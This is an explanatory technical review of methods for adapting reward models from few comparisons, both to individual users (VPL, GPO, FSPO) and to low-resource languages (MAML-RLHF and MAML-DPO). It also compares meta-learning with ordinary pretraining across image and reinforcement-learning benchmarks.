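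Fitting a whole model to each person is worse still when data are this scarce. As a baseline, *EXACT* trained a separate low-rank adapter on each person's comparisons. The adapters' accuracy for ten PRISM participants was 54.8%, 58.9% and 49.6% with three base models. With plenty of data, Dong and colleagues found individual models second only to a method that combined a shared model with a learned vector for each user. But where users disagreed strongly, training on one user's preferences made the reward model worse at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers, by up to 20%. Changing only two weights leaves less room for this kind of damage, although Cai and colleagues note that their method doesn't enforce safety limits.

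### VPL: a vector inferred from comparisons

In variational preference learning (VPL), a second network, the encoder, infers a vector from a person's comparisons and passes it to the reward model, so VPL doesn't need to fit anything for a new person. During training, VPL adds noise to the vector so that nearby vectors give similar rewards. Without the noise, the reward model might learn sensible rewards only for the exact vectors of people in the training data, and fail on a new person whose vector lies between them.

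VPL adapts to a new person in one pass through the encoder, so no gradient step can correct the result if the encoder misses relevant information. Bose and colleagues found that VPL's vectors hardly changed as a new person supplied more comparisons, so its accuracy barely improved. Cai and colleagues, however, saw steady improvement. VPL's largest advantage over joint training came in Bose and colleagues' Reddit experiment with 100 comparisons per training annotator, where it scored 62.9% against 60.0%. With 150 comparisons, joint training scored higher.

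### Group Preference Optimization

In-context adaptation is another option, but just pasting a person's past comparisons into the prompt may not be enough. Dong and colleagues retrieved the three most relevant comparisons for each new prompt and gave them to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but it predicted preferences hardly better than chance. Much stronger models have appeared since, but this result explains why researchers began to train models for in-context adaptation.

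Group Preference Optimization (GPO) adds a small transformer that predicts a person's next choice from embeddings of their earlier comparisons, not the full text. Its training resembles MAML's outer loop. In each round, the transformer receives some of one person's comparisons as context and predicts others, and training updates its weights based on the errors. The transformer adapts to the person through its activations as it reads the context, instead of through the gradient steps of MAML's inner loop.

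GPO's best result comes from Dong and colleagues' test on new users in a version of PersonalLLM. With between 30 and 300 comparisons, GPO approached the accuracy of individual reward models trained on a user's full set of about 100,000 comparisons. It did much better than a model trained jointly on everyone and then fine-tuned for one pass on the new user's comparisons. But GPO failed to learn individual preferences in a dataset where users had directly opposed tastes, and more training data didn't help. On PRISM, with about ten comparisons per person, Cai and colleagues found it no better than joint training.

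### FSPO: comparisons in the prompt

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO) puts a user's comparisons into the prompt as text. Singh and colleagues trained Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion weights, on data from the invented users described earlier. Each training example contains four or eight of one user's comparisons, followed by a new question with a preferred and a rejected answer. Training makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer.

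FSPO needs no separate reward model, because the language model's own probabilities define the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability the trained model gives to answer y after reading the examples and the question, π₀(y) is the probability the model gave before preference training, and β is a constant. Training pulls the difference in reward between the preferred and the rejected answer towards ½. This fixed target stops the difference from growing without limit, as it could under the Bradley–Terry loss because the invented users are so consistent.

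In an optional extra stage, the model writes a description of the user based on the comparisons, then uses it to answer the question. Because the description is readable, the user could in principle check and correct it, which is hardly possible with two weights or a vector.

Singh and colleagues tested answers to general questions from 1,500 invented users. GPT-4o, which knew each user's description, judged how often an answer beat one from the original Llama model:

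| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, no further training | 63.2% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers, with examples in the prompt | 62.8% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Preference training without personalisation | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Original model given the user's true description | 90.9% |

Training on everybody's preferences without personalisation produced a win rate of 72.4%, higher than any personalised method except FSPO. FSPO therefore added about 10 points, or 18 with the written description. Its win rate was 65.7% with one comparison, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight, so it needed more than four comparisons to beat preference training without personalisation.

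In the most valuable test, Singh and colleagues recruited 50 real people through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each participant made nine comparisons, which went into the prompt. They then chose between two answers to each of 11 new questions, without knowing which answer was personalised. They preferred FSPO's answer 68% of the time against the original model and 72% of the time against a model fine-tuned on varied answers. The researchers matched the answers in length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so those features can't explain the preference.

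This is better evidence of usefulness than a small gain in predicting old choices, because the participants judged new answers, and preferences learned from invented users carried over to real ones. But the study left out the most important comparison, which was between FSPO and a model trained on preferences without personalisation. Among the invented users, that model achieved more than two thirds of FSPO's advantage over the original model. Having real people compare the two would have shown how much of the 68% came from adapting to the individual.

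FSPO's accuracy on PRISM is harder to interpret. Singh and colleagues report 82.8%, against 61.7% for preference training without personalisation, while every method in Cai and colleagues' comparison scored below 66%. The FSPO paper describes the test comparisons as held out but doesn't explain how the data were divided. Overlap between comparisons from the same turn may explain the high accuracy. If the prompt shows that someone preferred response A to B and B to C, the model can infer that they prefer A to C without knowing anything about their taste. Keeping all comparisons from the same conversation on one side of the split would rule this out.

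### Benchmarks from 2026

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these approaches on 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question has one answer that meets that user's particular requirements and one that was written to ignore them. Human raters found both kinds of answer good in general, but rated those that ignored the requirements somewhat less helpful. A language model given the true requirements picked the right answer 98% to 99% of the time.

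The researchers trained each method on other data and then supplied a text description of the user. The table averages their results over three subject areas, for two sizes of the underlying language model:

| Method | 3 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 68.5% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 67.1% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 66.1% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 56.3% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 52.7% | 55.3% |

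SynthesizeMe, a 2025 method, normally writes a description of a person from past comparisons and gives it to a language model acting as the judge. With the smaller language model, the simple Bradley–Terry model scores highest, and its score rises to 70.4% without the description. VPL moves from second-last with the smaller model to first with the larger one. The ranking depends so much on the underlying model that none of the methods can be called the best in general.

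The benchmark also can't test how well MAML adapts to a user from a few comparisons, because it has only one question per user and no earlier comparisons by that user. Ma and colleagues therefore had to replace each method's usual way of adapting with the text description. They found that giving ordinary reward models a user's raw history made them less accurate, while first turning the history into a list of likely requirements restored the accuracy and often improved it. FSPO's written descriptions work in a similar way.

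*P-GenRM* takes a related approach on 720 people from PRISM and 131 from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers. Its reward model writes an evaluation before giving a score, which is slower than computing the score directly. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) returns to changing weights, by training the reward model further at the time of use. It tests this on PersonalLLM and two other datasets with constructed preferences, so the results concern artificial users. None of these benchmarks includes a test of Meta Reward Modeling and FSPO on the same real people, with the same ten comparisons per person. Such a test would show whether adapting weights or reading examples works better.

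## Adapting a reward model to a language with little data

Kannada and Malayalam have far less preference data for training a reward model than English does. Lin and colleagues treat each language as a task and train a model on comparisons in languages with more data, so that it can adapt to a new language with only 100 comparisons. That is about ten times as many as a typical PRISM participant provides.

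### Meta-training the reward model or the policy

In the first of their two methods, MAML-RLHF, the reward model learns a new language in three stages:

1. First-order MAML trains the reward model's initialisation on comparisons in four other languages.
2. The reward model adapts to 100 comparisons in the target language.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO trains a policy on the adapted model's scores.

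MAML-DPO has no separate reward model. It applies MAML to the policy itself, using the loss that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. If a policy should earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward, so one can also work backwards from a policy's probabilities to the reward it is best for. Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts that implied reward into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on the comparisons directly, without reinforcement learning:

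−log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. FSPO uses the same implied reward. With β = 0.1, a predicted preference of 73% requires the preferred answer to become about 22,000 times more probable relative to the rejected one. For answers of 100 tokens, this is only about 10% per token.

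### One judge for 26 languages

Most of the experiments use a dataset that Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Okapi*. They had ChatGPT translate 158,000 English instructions into 26 languages. For 42,000 instructions in each language, a language model wrote several responses. ChatGPT then translated these into English and ranked them for correctness, coherence and naturalness. Lai and colleagues added the translation into English because ChatGPT was better at judging English.

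The tasks differ in language but hardly in the preferences they reflect, because the same judge applied the same criteria to every response. The data has no equivalent of the users who prefer opposite lengths, whose labels cancel out in joint training, so joint training should be a strong competitor to MAML. Ranking translations can hide flaws in the original responses, because ChatGPT may fix a clumsy Kannada sentence while translating it.

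Lin and colleagues warn that their method may carry norms from languages with plenty of data into others, and that it doesn't guarantee that a model suits a particular community. Experiments on Okapi can't detect this problem because no speakers of the languages ranked the responses.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Lin and colleagues prove that first-order MAML finds nearly the best initialisation for a simple kind of reward model. Its reward is φ · ψ(x, y), where ψ is a fixed vector of features for prompt x and response y, and training changes only the weights φ. The theorem also makes three assumptions:

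- The length of the weight vector φ is at most B.
- The comparisons cover every direction in feature space. If d is the difference between two responses' features, the average of (d · w)² is at least ν for every vector w of length 1. If both responses in every pair were equally long, the data would contain no information about length, and ν would be zero.
- The languages don't differ too much. The average squared distance between one language's gradient and the mean gradient is at most σ².

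Let φ* be the initialisation with the lowest MAML loss and φ̂ the one that first-order MAML finds. With a small enough inner step size α, and after a number of rounds proportional to 1/(α²σ²), the theorem gives

‖φ̂ − φ*‖ ≤ 2ασ/m

where m is the smallest curvature of the MAML loss. The proof starts from the result of Fallah and colleagues that the first-order version can bring the outer gradient down to a level proportional to ασ. In a bowl-shaped loss, a small gradient occurs only near the bottom, so φ̂ must be close to φ*.

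The Bradley–Terry loss is bowl-shaped for linear rewards when the comparisons cover every direction. The MAML loss might not be, because the inner step bends it. Lin and colleagues show that it keeps its shape if

α < m₀/(8 + 2m₀), with m₀ = ν/(2(1 + e^(2B)))

This limit on the inner step size α is very strict. If d has a length of at most 2, as assumed, then with 4,096 features ν can't exceed 4/4,096, or about 0.001. If B is 1, α must then be below about 0.000007. The gradient's length is at most 2, so one inner step moves the weights by less than 0.000015. Under these conditions, MAML is almost the same as joint training. Larger steps may well work, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

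It also does not cover deep networks, whose features change during training, and it bounds the distance to the best initialisation but not how well that initialisation performs after 100 comparisons. Lin and colleagues prove a result of the same form for MAML-DPO when the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt.

### When the theory favours MAML over joint training

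Gradient descent needs fewer steps if it starts closer to the best weights, so for DPO, Lin and colleagues compare initialisations by their average squared distance from the languages' best weights. If the inner step size α is small, this distance for MAML equals the distance for joint training minus 2αΦ, plus terms of order α². Φ is positive if MAML moves the initialisation from the joint-training solution towards the plain average of the languages' best weights.

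In the earlier example with two tasks, the best weights were 0 and 4, which average 2, but joint training started at 3 because task B had the greater curvature. With a small α, full MAML starts at about 3 − 3α, which is closer to 2, so Φ is positive. If both tasks had the same curvature, joint training would start at 2 and Φ would be zero. Lin and colleagues expect Φ to be positive in general, but they don't prove it.

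A large step size α can undo this advantage. In the example, where α is 0.25, full MAML started at 1 and joint training at 3, which are equally far from 2. The average squared distance from the best weights is 5 for both, yet MAML's loss after one step was less than half of joint training's. Distance is therefore an imperfect measure of how good an initialisation is.

A separate theorem compares MAML-DPO with a policy trained only on the target language. The predicted saving in steps grows with the logarithm of Rμ/(2σ²), where μ is the smallest curvature of a language's loss and R is how far the DPO loss is from its minimum after the policy has learned to imitate example answers. Joint training gets essentially the same saving. In theory, then, most of the benefit comes from using other languages, and the inner loop adds only a small amount proportional to α. This analysis compares how many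 steps are guaranteed to be enough, and either method might need fewer.

### Reward models with 100 comparisons

Lin and colleagues tested two policies, the 7.1-billion-weight multilingual language model BLOOM and a 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma 3. The smaller policy's reward model was a 1.7-billion-weight BLOOM. They usually meta-trained on four of five Romance languages (French, Italian, Spanish, Catalan and Romanian), with 16,000 comparisons per language for reward models and 12,000 for DPO. The target was either the fifth Romance language or a language from another family.

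The joint-training baseline trains on the same multilingual data without the inner loop, then adapts to the same 100 comparisons. A second baseline trains only on the target language. With the larger BLOOM model on one H200 graphics card, meta-training a reward model took ten hours, joint training took eight hours, and adaptation took 15 minutes.

Another reward model, trained on the whole preference dataset, served as the judge. The win rate is the share of 1,000 prompts on which it scored a policy's answer above the untrained policy's. These are the results for MAML-RLHF with Gemma:

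| Target language | MAML-RLHF | Joint training | Target language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.2% | 64.6% | 49.1% |
| Catalan | 63.3% | 63.0% | 50.0% |
| Romanian | 85.2% | 63.4% | 60.3% |
| Arabic | 76.9% | 59.3% | 50.7% |
| Slovak | 77.3% | 75.6% | 76.2% |
| Indonesian | 82.1% | 44.2% | 48.7% |

The paper highlights a win rate up to 33.4% higher, which is the difference in percentage points between MAML-RLHF and training on Indonesian alone. MAML-RLHF leads joint training by less than two points in French, Catalan and Slovak, and by more than 17 in the other three languages. The Arabic lead is less certain than it looks, because both methods have standard errors of 6 to 7 points. Joint training worked well in Slovak but did worse than no training at all in Indonesian, so it may have been badly tuned for some languages.

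The table also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the reward model, because in the Gemma experiments Lin and colleagues used MAML for the policy's imitation training as well. They report reward model accuracy separately for Arabic, Slovak and Indonesian, and in all three the meta-trained model predicted comparisons better than the baseline throughout adaptation. In Slovak, however, the meta-trained reward model raised the policy's win rate by only one point over training on Slovak alone.

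### Policies with 100 comparisons

MAML-DPO leads joint training more consistently. With Gemma and 100 comparisons, the win rates were:

| Target language | MAML-DPO | Joint training | Target language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 66.9% | 66.3% | 53.8% |
| Catalan | 70.6% | 69.8% | 63.5% |
| Romanian | 79.8% | 59.5% | 51.6% |
| Arabic | 75.4% | 61.1% | 53.7% |
| Slovak | 79.7% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
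| Indonesian | 76.9% | 63.6% | 49.0% |
| Malayalam | 65.0% | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| Kannada | 78.4% | 57.4% | 59.3% |

With the larger BLOOM, MAML-DPO led joint training by 1.4 points in French, 2.3 in Catalan and 4.6 in Romanian. These leads were slightly larger than with Gemma in French and Catalan, but much smaller in Romanian. MAML-DPO also matched or beat a baseline that used GPT-4o to translate prompts into a language with plentiful data and translate the answers back.

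A lead of 20 points is hard to explain if the inner loop adds only a small amount, as the theory holds. Lin and colleagues also infer from the theory that harder languages should gain more over target-only training, citing Romanian and Indonesian. But Malayalam and Kannada each make up about 0.02% or less of the web pages in Common Crawl, a standard source of training text, while Indonesian makes up 0.8%. MAML-DPO gained 28 points in Indonesian, 19 in Kannada and 11 in Malayalam. If scarce text makes a language hard, these gains don't follow the predicted order.

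The data needed may also exceed one hundred comparisons. In the BLOOM experiments with DPO, Lin and colleagues kept the version of each model with the lowest validation loss. Someone working in a language with little data would presumably have to collect extra comparisons for validation.

### What a high win rate means

The win rates come from a judge model trained on ChatGPT's rankings, and no people judged the answers. In the RLHF experiments, the judge has the same architecture as the reward model that trained the policy, and both learned from the same kind of rankings. If both models overrate a kind of answer, the policy can raise its win rate by producing more of it.

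The opponent, the untrained Gemma, was also weak. When Lin and colleagues asked it in Romanian for three marketing strategies, it replied in English, mostly with questions and generic advice. After MAML-DPO, the model answered mainly in Romanian and suggested newsletters and online promotion, but with malformed phrases and repetition. A policy can evidently win about 80% of comparisons in Romanian and still write the language poorly. A gain over this opponent may partly reflect learning to answer in the right language, which is useful but a weak test of preference learning.

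Answer length and refusals seem unlikely to explain MAML-DPO's lead in the Romance languages, where it stayed ahead after a correction for length and refused fewer than 2% of prompts.

### Joint training overtakes MAML with more data

With 40,000 comparisons in the target language, the result depended on the model:

| Target language | BLOOM, MAML-DPO | BLOOM, joint training | Gemma, MAML-DPO | Gemma, joint training |
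|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 71.4% | 73.7% | 75.4% | 65.6% |
| Catalan | 68.2% | 71.1% | 74.5% | 70.3% |
| Romanian | 67.3% | 69.6% | 88.2% | 80.2% |

On BLOOM, joint training scored highest in all three languages, by two to three points. Lin and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because meta-training used fewer than 20,000 comparisons and its effect should fade once there are more than that in the target language. That would explain why MAML's lead over target-only training shrinks, but not why joint training, which used the same multilingual data, does better.

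On Gemma, MAML's lead over joint training grew instead. In French it rose from 0.9 points with 4,000 comparisons to 9.8 with 40,000. But joint training's win rate in French stayed at about 66% whether it had 100, 4,000 or 40,000 comparisons. Its training settings were probably at fault, since 400 times as much data didn't improve it, so the 9.8-point gap probably overstates MAML's advantage.

Results for reward models were mixed. With Gemma and 40,000 comparisons, MAML-RLHF beat joint training by 3.9 points in Catalan and 2.0 in Romanian but lost by 2.6 in French. It beat target-only training by 3 to 16 points in every test with 8,000 comparisons or more. Lin and colleagues give no error bars for these larger experiments, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

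### Distant languages and English reward models

Lin and colleagues tested whether meta-training on related languages helps more. They meta-trained BLOOM separately on three groups of languages, then adapted it using 100 French comparisons. One group contained four Romance languages, another Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi, and the last Chinese, Bengali, Malayalam and Kannada. The win rates overlapped within their standard errors, and the group with Vietnamese had the highest average. Using four Romance languages instead of two helped slightly.

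This result may reflect Okapi as much as MAML, since all the languages share the same instructions and judge. Any difference was also likely to be small, because meta-training on Romance languages had raised the French win rate by only eight points over target-only training. Still, research on training policies with reinforcement learning has produced similar results. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) reports that Bengali was the best source language for improving two models' results in Chinese. It also reports that transfer was weaker for languages with little data, such as Swahili and Telugu, where training in the language itself helped more.

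If preferences carry over this easily, a reward model may not need to adapt at all. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained a multilingual language model as a reward model on English preferences. It ranked answers usefully in most of the languages they tested, without training on comparisons in those languages. They then used its rankings to train two policies and tested each in 15 languages with two judges. Each policy beat its untrained version in 28 of the 30 tests.

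*Relic* (2025) finds that reward models trained on high-resource languages are often unreliable in low-resource Indic languages, and proposes adding examples to the prompt, a form of in-context adaptation. Malayalam and Kannada are low-resource Indic languages, so MAML's leads over the baselines there are the most relevant to its purpose. However, those leads come from MAML-DPO, and Lin and colleagues did not compare it with an unadapted English reward model or with one given 100 Kannada comparisons in its prompt.

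## When the method fails, and when ordinary pretraining does as well

In Lin and colleagues' experiments with BLOOM, joint training overtook MAML once the target language had 40,000 comparisons. MAML can also fail, or do no better than simpler methods, when data are scarce. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition and robot control, where researchers have compared MAML with ordinary pretraining since 2017.

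### Memorisation

MAML can learn to ignore the support set when the input alone is enough to identify its task. The network can then store the answers to all the training tasks in its initial weights. The query loss is already low before adaptation, so outer-loop training does little to make the inner step useful. On a new task the stored answers are wrong, and the inner step barely corrects them.

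Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this memorisation. When it is complete, the model's prediction for an input doesn't depend on the support set. Memorisation can be detected only on held-out tasks, because a model that has memorised a training task also does well on the new examples in that task's query set.

Few-shot image tests normally prevent memorisation by shuffling the labels. A character might be class 3 in one task and class 17 in the next, so the model has to use the support set to identify the character's current label. Yin and colleagues removed this protection from Omniglot by giving each of the 1,200 training characters a fixed label from 1 to 20. MAML's network then classified 99.2% of the training tasks' examples correctly before any adaptation. After adapting to one example of each new character, it classified only 7.8% of new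 characters' examples correctly, compared with 5% for guessing.

Their remedy penalises the information stored in the weights that the inner loop doesn't adapt. Each of these weights becomes a normal distribution with a learned mean μ and standard deviation s, and training draws a fresh value from it every round. The penalty for one weight is

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The penalty on a weight is zero when its mean μ is 0 and its standard deviation s is 1, which makes the weight pure noise. Holding a weight at 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. Storing the answers to many tasks takes many precise weights, so it incurs a large penalty. Adapted weights are not penalised, which favours getting the information from the support set. With the penalty, accuracy on new characters rose from 7.8% to 83.3%, and accuracy on the training tasks before adaptation fell to chance. *Meta-Regularization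 by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) reports a gain of about 36% on Omniglot from another form of regularisation.

Shuffling labels isn't always possible. In a second experiment, the network had to estimate how far an object had turned from a reference position, and each object had its own reference position. With only 50 training objects, a network could recognise each one and remember its reference position. The table gives the errors on 15 new objects:

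| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Joint training, then fine-tuning | 7.33 |
| The same with weight decay | 6.16 |
| MAML | 5.39 |
| MAML with the penalty | 2.26 |

The angles run from 0 to 10. If they are evenly spread, always answering 5 would give a mean squared error of about 8.3, and fine-tuning did little better. Yin and colleagues also found that networks that had memorised the objects had lower training error than networks that had learned to adapt, so choosing a model by its training error would pick the wrong one.

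For reward models, the risk of memorisation depends on how the tasks differ. If two users disagree about the same pair of answers, no fixed model can predict both judgements, so the model has to use the support set. But PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and a model may be able to recognise a user from a prompt's topic or style and predict that user's preferences without the support set. The risk is greater when each task is a language, because any sentence reveals its language. Lin and colleagues' data gave a model little to memorise about each language, since one judge applied the same criteria to all of them, but judgements by native speakers might give it more.

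A direct test of whether the model uses the support set is to adapt it to one person's comparisons and then score it on another person's. If accuracy is no lower than after adapting to the second person's own comparisons, either the model is ignoring the support set or the two people have the same taste. The equivalent of shuffling for reward models is to reverse all of a person's labels in half of the training rounds. This would force the model to use the support set, but it would also teach the model that people like wrong or rude answers as often as good ones, which would destroy the shared knowledge that pretraining is supposed to provide. A penalty on the weights seems better.

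### Too few tasks, or tasks too alike

Yin and colleagues also derive a bound on how much worse a model can do on new tasks than on the training tasks' query sets. With probability 1 − δ, the extra error is at most

(√(1/(2(K − 1))) + √(1/(2(n − 1)))) × √(C + ln(n(K + 1)/δ))

where n is the number of training tasks, K is the number of query examples per task, and C is the total penalty on the weights. The first bracket shows which kind of data is scarce. Cai and colleagues' Reddit experiments had 20 training annotators with about 135 query comparisons each, so the term for tasks is 0.16 and the term for examples is 0.06. On PRISM, with about 640 training participants and perhaps nine query comparisons each, the terms are 0.03 and 0.25. More people would therefore help most on Reddit, and more comparisons per person on PRISM.

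The bound is much too loose to predict accuracy. For PRISM, with δ = 0.05, it allows 95 percentage points of extra error even if C is zero.

A large number of tasks doesn't help if they are all alike. In *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022) propose a way to measure how much tasks differ. They fit the last layer of a fixed network to each task and record how sensitive the network's predictions are to each of its weights, which gives one vector per task. The diversity coefficient is the average cosine distance between two tasks' vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors all point the same way. For MiniImagenet it was 0.117, which Miranda and colleagues consider low.

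A network pretrained to distinguish all 64 training classes performed about as well as MAML when both used the same architecture and optimiser and were trained until they stopped improving. With five images per class, MAML reached 62.4% accuracy, and the pretrained network, with a new last layer fitted to the support set, reached 60.1%, a difference within the margin of error. The two methods also performed similarly with smaller and larger versions of the network.

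The method of adapting the pretrained network mattered far more. Its accuracy was only 25.1% when it was adapted with five of MAML's gradient steps instead of a new last layer fitted by logistic regression. Testing only the gradient steps would have made MAML look 37 points better. Weak joint-training results in reward-model experiments, such as Lin and colleagues' result for Indonesian, may also be due to the adaptation method.

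To help, more varied tasks must differ in what the model has to adapt to. Different prompts don't help if everyone would judge them the same way. For reward models, it is simpler to measure how often two people disagree about the same pair of responses, and how consistent each person's disagreements are. If people hardly differ, a shared reward model is enough.

### New tasks far from the training tasks

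Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, trained several methods on MiniImagenet's everyday objects and animals, then tested them on telling species of birds apart. Their baseline was ordinary pretraining on all the training classes, after which they froze the network and trained a new last layer for 100 steps. With five images per species, the results were:

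| Method | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and a new last layer | 65.6% |
| The same with a cosine-similarity layer | 62.0% |
| Prototypical networks | 62.0% |
| Relation networks | 57.7% |
| Matching networks | 53.1% |
| MAML | 51.3% |

MAML came last, 14 points behind the baseline. When both methods had trained on other species of birds, MAML was almost 12 points ahead, though on a smaller network. Its initialisation suited tasks like those in training, and it had only a few gradient steps to adapt to different ones.

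The example with two tasks shows why the number of steps matters. Full MAML started at a weight of 1, with a step size of 0.25. Suppose a new task has the same curvature as task A but its best weight is 10. One step moves the weight only to 3.25 and leaves a loss of 22.8, while 20 steps bring it within 0.03 of the best value. Chen and colleagues found that MAML improved considerably when they let it adapt for 100 steps, especially on the birds.

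Longer adaptation is therefore the first remedy to try, but it needs enough data to identify the best weights. It may also be too slow to remove a strong assumption learned from the training tasks, like the one that kept Hejna and Sadigh's robot reaching for the door handle. For a very different task, random weights may be a better starting point. Testing each starting point on a small held-out set of comparisons from the new task would show which works best, but ten comparisons in total are too few to hold any out.

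### Small and mislabelled support sets

Extra gradient steps also give a network more opportunity to overfit. *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of adapting a large pretrained network to MiniImagenet tasks with one image per class. Other researchers had fine-tuned all the network's weights on the support set and reached 57.7% accuracy. Tian and colleagues used the same architecture but froze its weights, trained only a linear classifier on its features, and reached 61.1%. Fine-tuning on only five images had made the features worse.

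Scaling every feature vector to length 1 also helped, raising one-image accuracy on a smaller network from 58.7% to 61.6%. The same step is easy to add to a reward model that adapts only its last layer, where it keeps responses with unusually large features from dominating the gradient.

Image benchmarks contain few wrong labels, so they provide little evidence about the effect of careless judges. The Bradley–Terry loss suggests that a wrong label is most harmful late in adaptation. Suppose a user judges five pairs that differ by the same amount in one feature, and gets one wrong. When the feature's weight is zero, every label pulls equally hard on it, so the four correct labels easily outweigh the mistake. Once the model scores the option the user actually prefers 2 points higher, each correct label pulls with a force of 0.12 and the wrong one with 0.88, more than the other four combined.

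A model with one weight can only fit a compromise, in this case a difference of 1.39 and a probability of 80%, which is right here because four out of five labels agree. A large network can also fit the mistake, using some accidental feature of that pair. Stopping early, adapting few weights, penalising distance from the initialisation and flipping some support labels during meta-training (as described earlier) all limit this damage. None of these helps much once a judge's accuracy falls too low. In Hejna and Sadigh's small test, results worsened when accuracy was below 75%.

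### Is a good representation enough?

Chen and colleagues showed that much of MAML's large lead over fine-tuning on MiniImagenet in 2017 came from a weak baseline. Earlier researchers had pretrained their networks without data augmentation, which means cropping, flipping and recolouring the images at random, and the networks had overfitted. Tian and colleagues then raised the baseline further:

| Method and network | One image per class | Five images per class |
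|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 2017 result | 28.9% | 49.8% |
| MAML, four layers (Chen and colleagues) | 46.5% | 62.7% |
| New last layer, four layers (Chen and colleagues) | 42.1% | 62.5% |
| Cosine-similarity layer, four layers (Chen and colleagues) | 48.2% | 66.4% |
| Linear classifier, four layers (Tian and colleagues) | 55.3% | 71.6% |
| Linear classifier, 12 layers (Tian and colleagues) | 62.0% | 79.6% |

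Chen and colleagues' simplest baseline matched MAML with five images. With one image it was four points behind, but replacing its last layer with one based on cosine similarity put it slightly ahead.

Tian and colleagues' 12-layer network beat MAML's published 48.7% by 13 points. About half of that gap comes from the larger network, since their four-layer version leads MAML by less than seven points. The two four-layer baselines are also 13 points apart with one image per class, although both pretrain on the same 64 classes and then fit a new last layer. Evidently, how researchers train a baseline can affect accuracy more than the choice of method does.

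Tian and colleagues trained only on ImageNet photographs and tested on Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets that includes textures, fungi and traffic signs. Their linear classifier averaged 68.0% accuracy. The best published result for each dataset, chosen from seven methods and three architectures, averaged 60.9%. Features that a network learned from unlabelled images were about as good as those learned with labels with five images per class, and one to three points worse with one.

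This is strong evidence for image recognition. Whether the result carries over to reward models depends on its cause. In the image tests, a photograph of a dog shows a dog in every task, so all the tasks can be merged into one classification problem with 64 consistent answers. Tian and colleagues suspected this mattered, so they trained a version with a shared network but a separate last layer for each task. With one example image per class, its accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 62.0% for the version trained on the merged problem.

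People's preferences can't always be merged this way, because users may label the same pair differently. The nearest equivalent is a shared network with separate weights for each person, as in LoRe. Cai and colleagues found that this did worse on PRISM than ignoring individual differences. However, a reward model also gets good features from the language model it starts from, whose training text covers brevity, politeness and bullet points in far more contexts than any set of comparisons could.

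MAML may also learn better features than its main results suggest. Raghu and colleagues classified images by similarity and found that MAML's features beat those of an ordinary 64-class network by almost nine points with one image per class. Miranda and colleagues instead fitted a logistic regression to five images per class, and the two kinds of features performed about equally, at 59.7% and 60.1%. The choice of final classifier can apparently hide or create a gap this large.

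### Pretraining for reinforcement learning

Tian and colleagues suggested that MAML might still be the better choice in reinforcement learning. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022) tested this in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, using policies whose only input was images. They compared joint training followed by fine-tuning against Reptile and two methods that adapt without changing the policy's weights.

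The easiest of their three tests was a platform game with up to 10,000 training levels and 20 new ones. Joint training gave the best results on the new levels no matter how many training levels there were. Reptile also improved with fine-tuning but remained behind joint training, and a recurrent network, which was supposed to adapt through its memory, didn't improve.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm practised ten tasks, such as picking up cups, and then had to learn an eleventh. Joint training and Reptile did equally well, and much better than starting from random weights. The third test used Atari games, which have little in common with one another. After training on up to ten games, neither method had a clear advantage over random weights on five new ones. Mandi and colleagues acknowledge that ten games may be too few.

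Mandi and colleagues didn't test MAML itself, and they chose tasks that a policy can tell apart from a single image, such as Pong and Breakout. Joint training on these tasks therefore never contains contradictory goals. They describe changes to the reward alone, such as running forwards or backwards, as mere variations of one task, and note that meta-learning has worked well on these. But a reward model has to learn exactly these variations. Their results therefore apply better to a robot that needs a reward for an unfamiliar kind of task than to one that must learn what two people with different preferences want in the same kitchen.

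*Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (2023) tests learning from demonstrations on three simulated robots, with 1 to 50 examples. Joint training did better than meta-learning on the same training data. When there were more examples, even fine-tuning a network trained on only one standard environment was a practical alternative, because it requires no meta-training.

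### Twenty-one image benchmarks

In *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?* (2023), Miranda, Yu and colleagues disputed the usual view at the time, that pretraining beats meta-learning, with a larger study of 21 benchmarks. They again used the same architecture and optimiser for both methods and trained until the networks stopped improving. They measured the difference as an effect size, the gap between the two methods' average accuracies divided by how much accuracy varies from task to task. In most of their experiments, a gap of one percentage point corresponded to an effect size of about 0.06.

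Pretraining outperformed MAML by an average effect size of 0.09 on benchmarks with a diversity coefficient below 0.146, while MAML outperformed pretraining by an average of 0.105 on the more diverse ones. Both gaps are small. They amount to roughly one and a half to two percentage points, and even an effect size of 0.2 is usually considered small.

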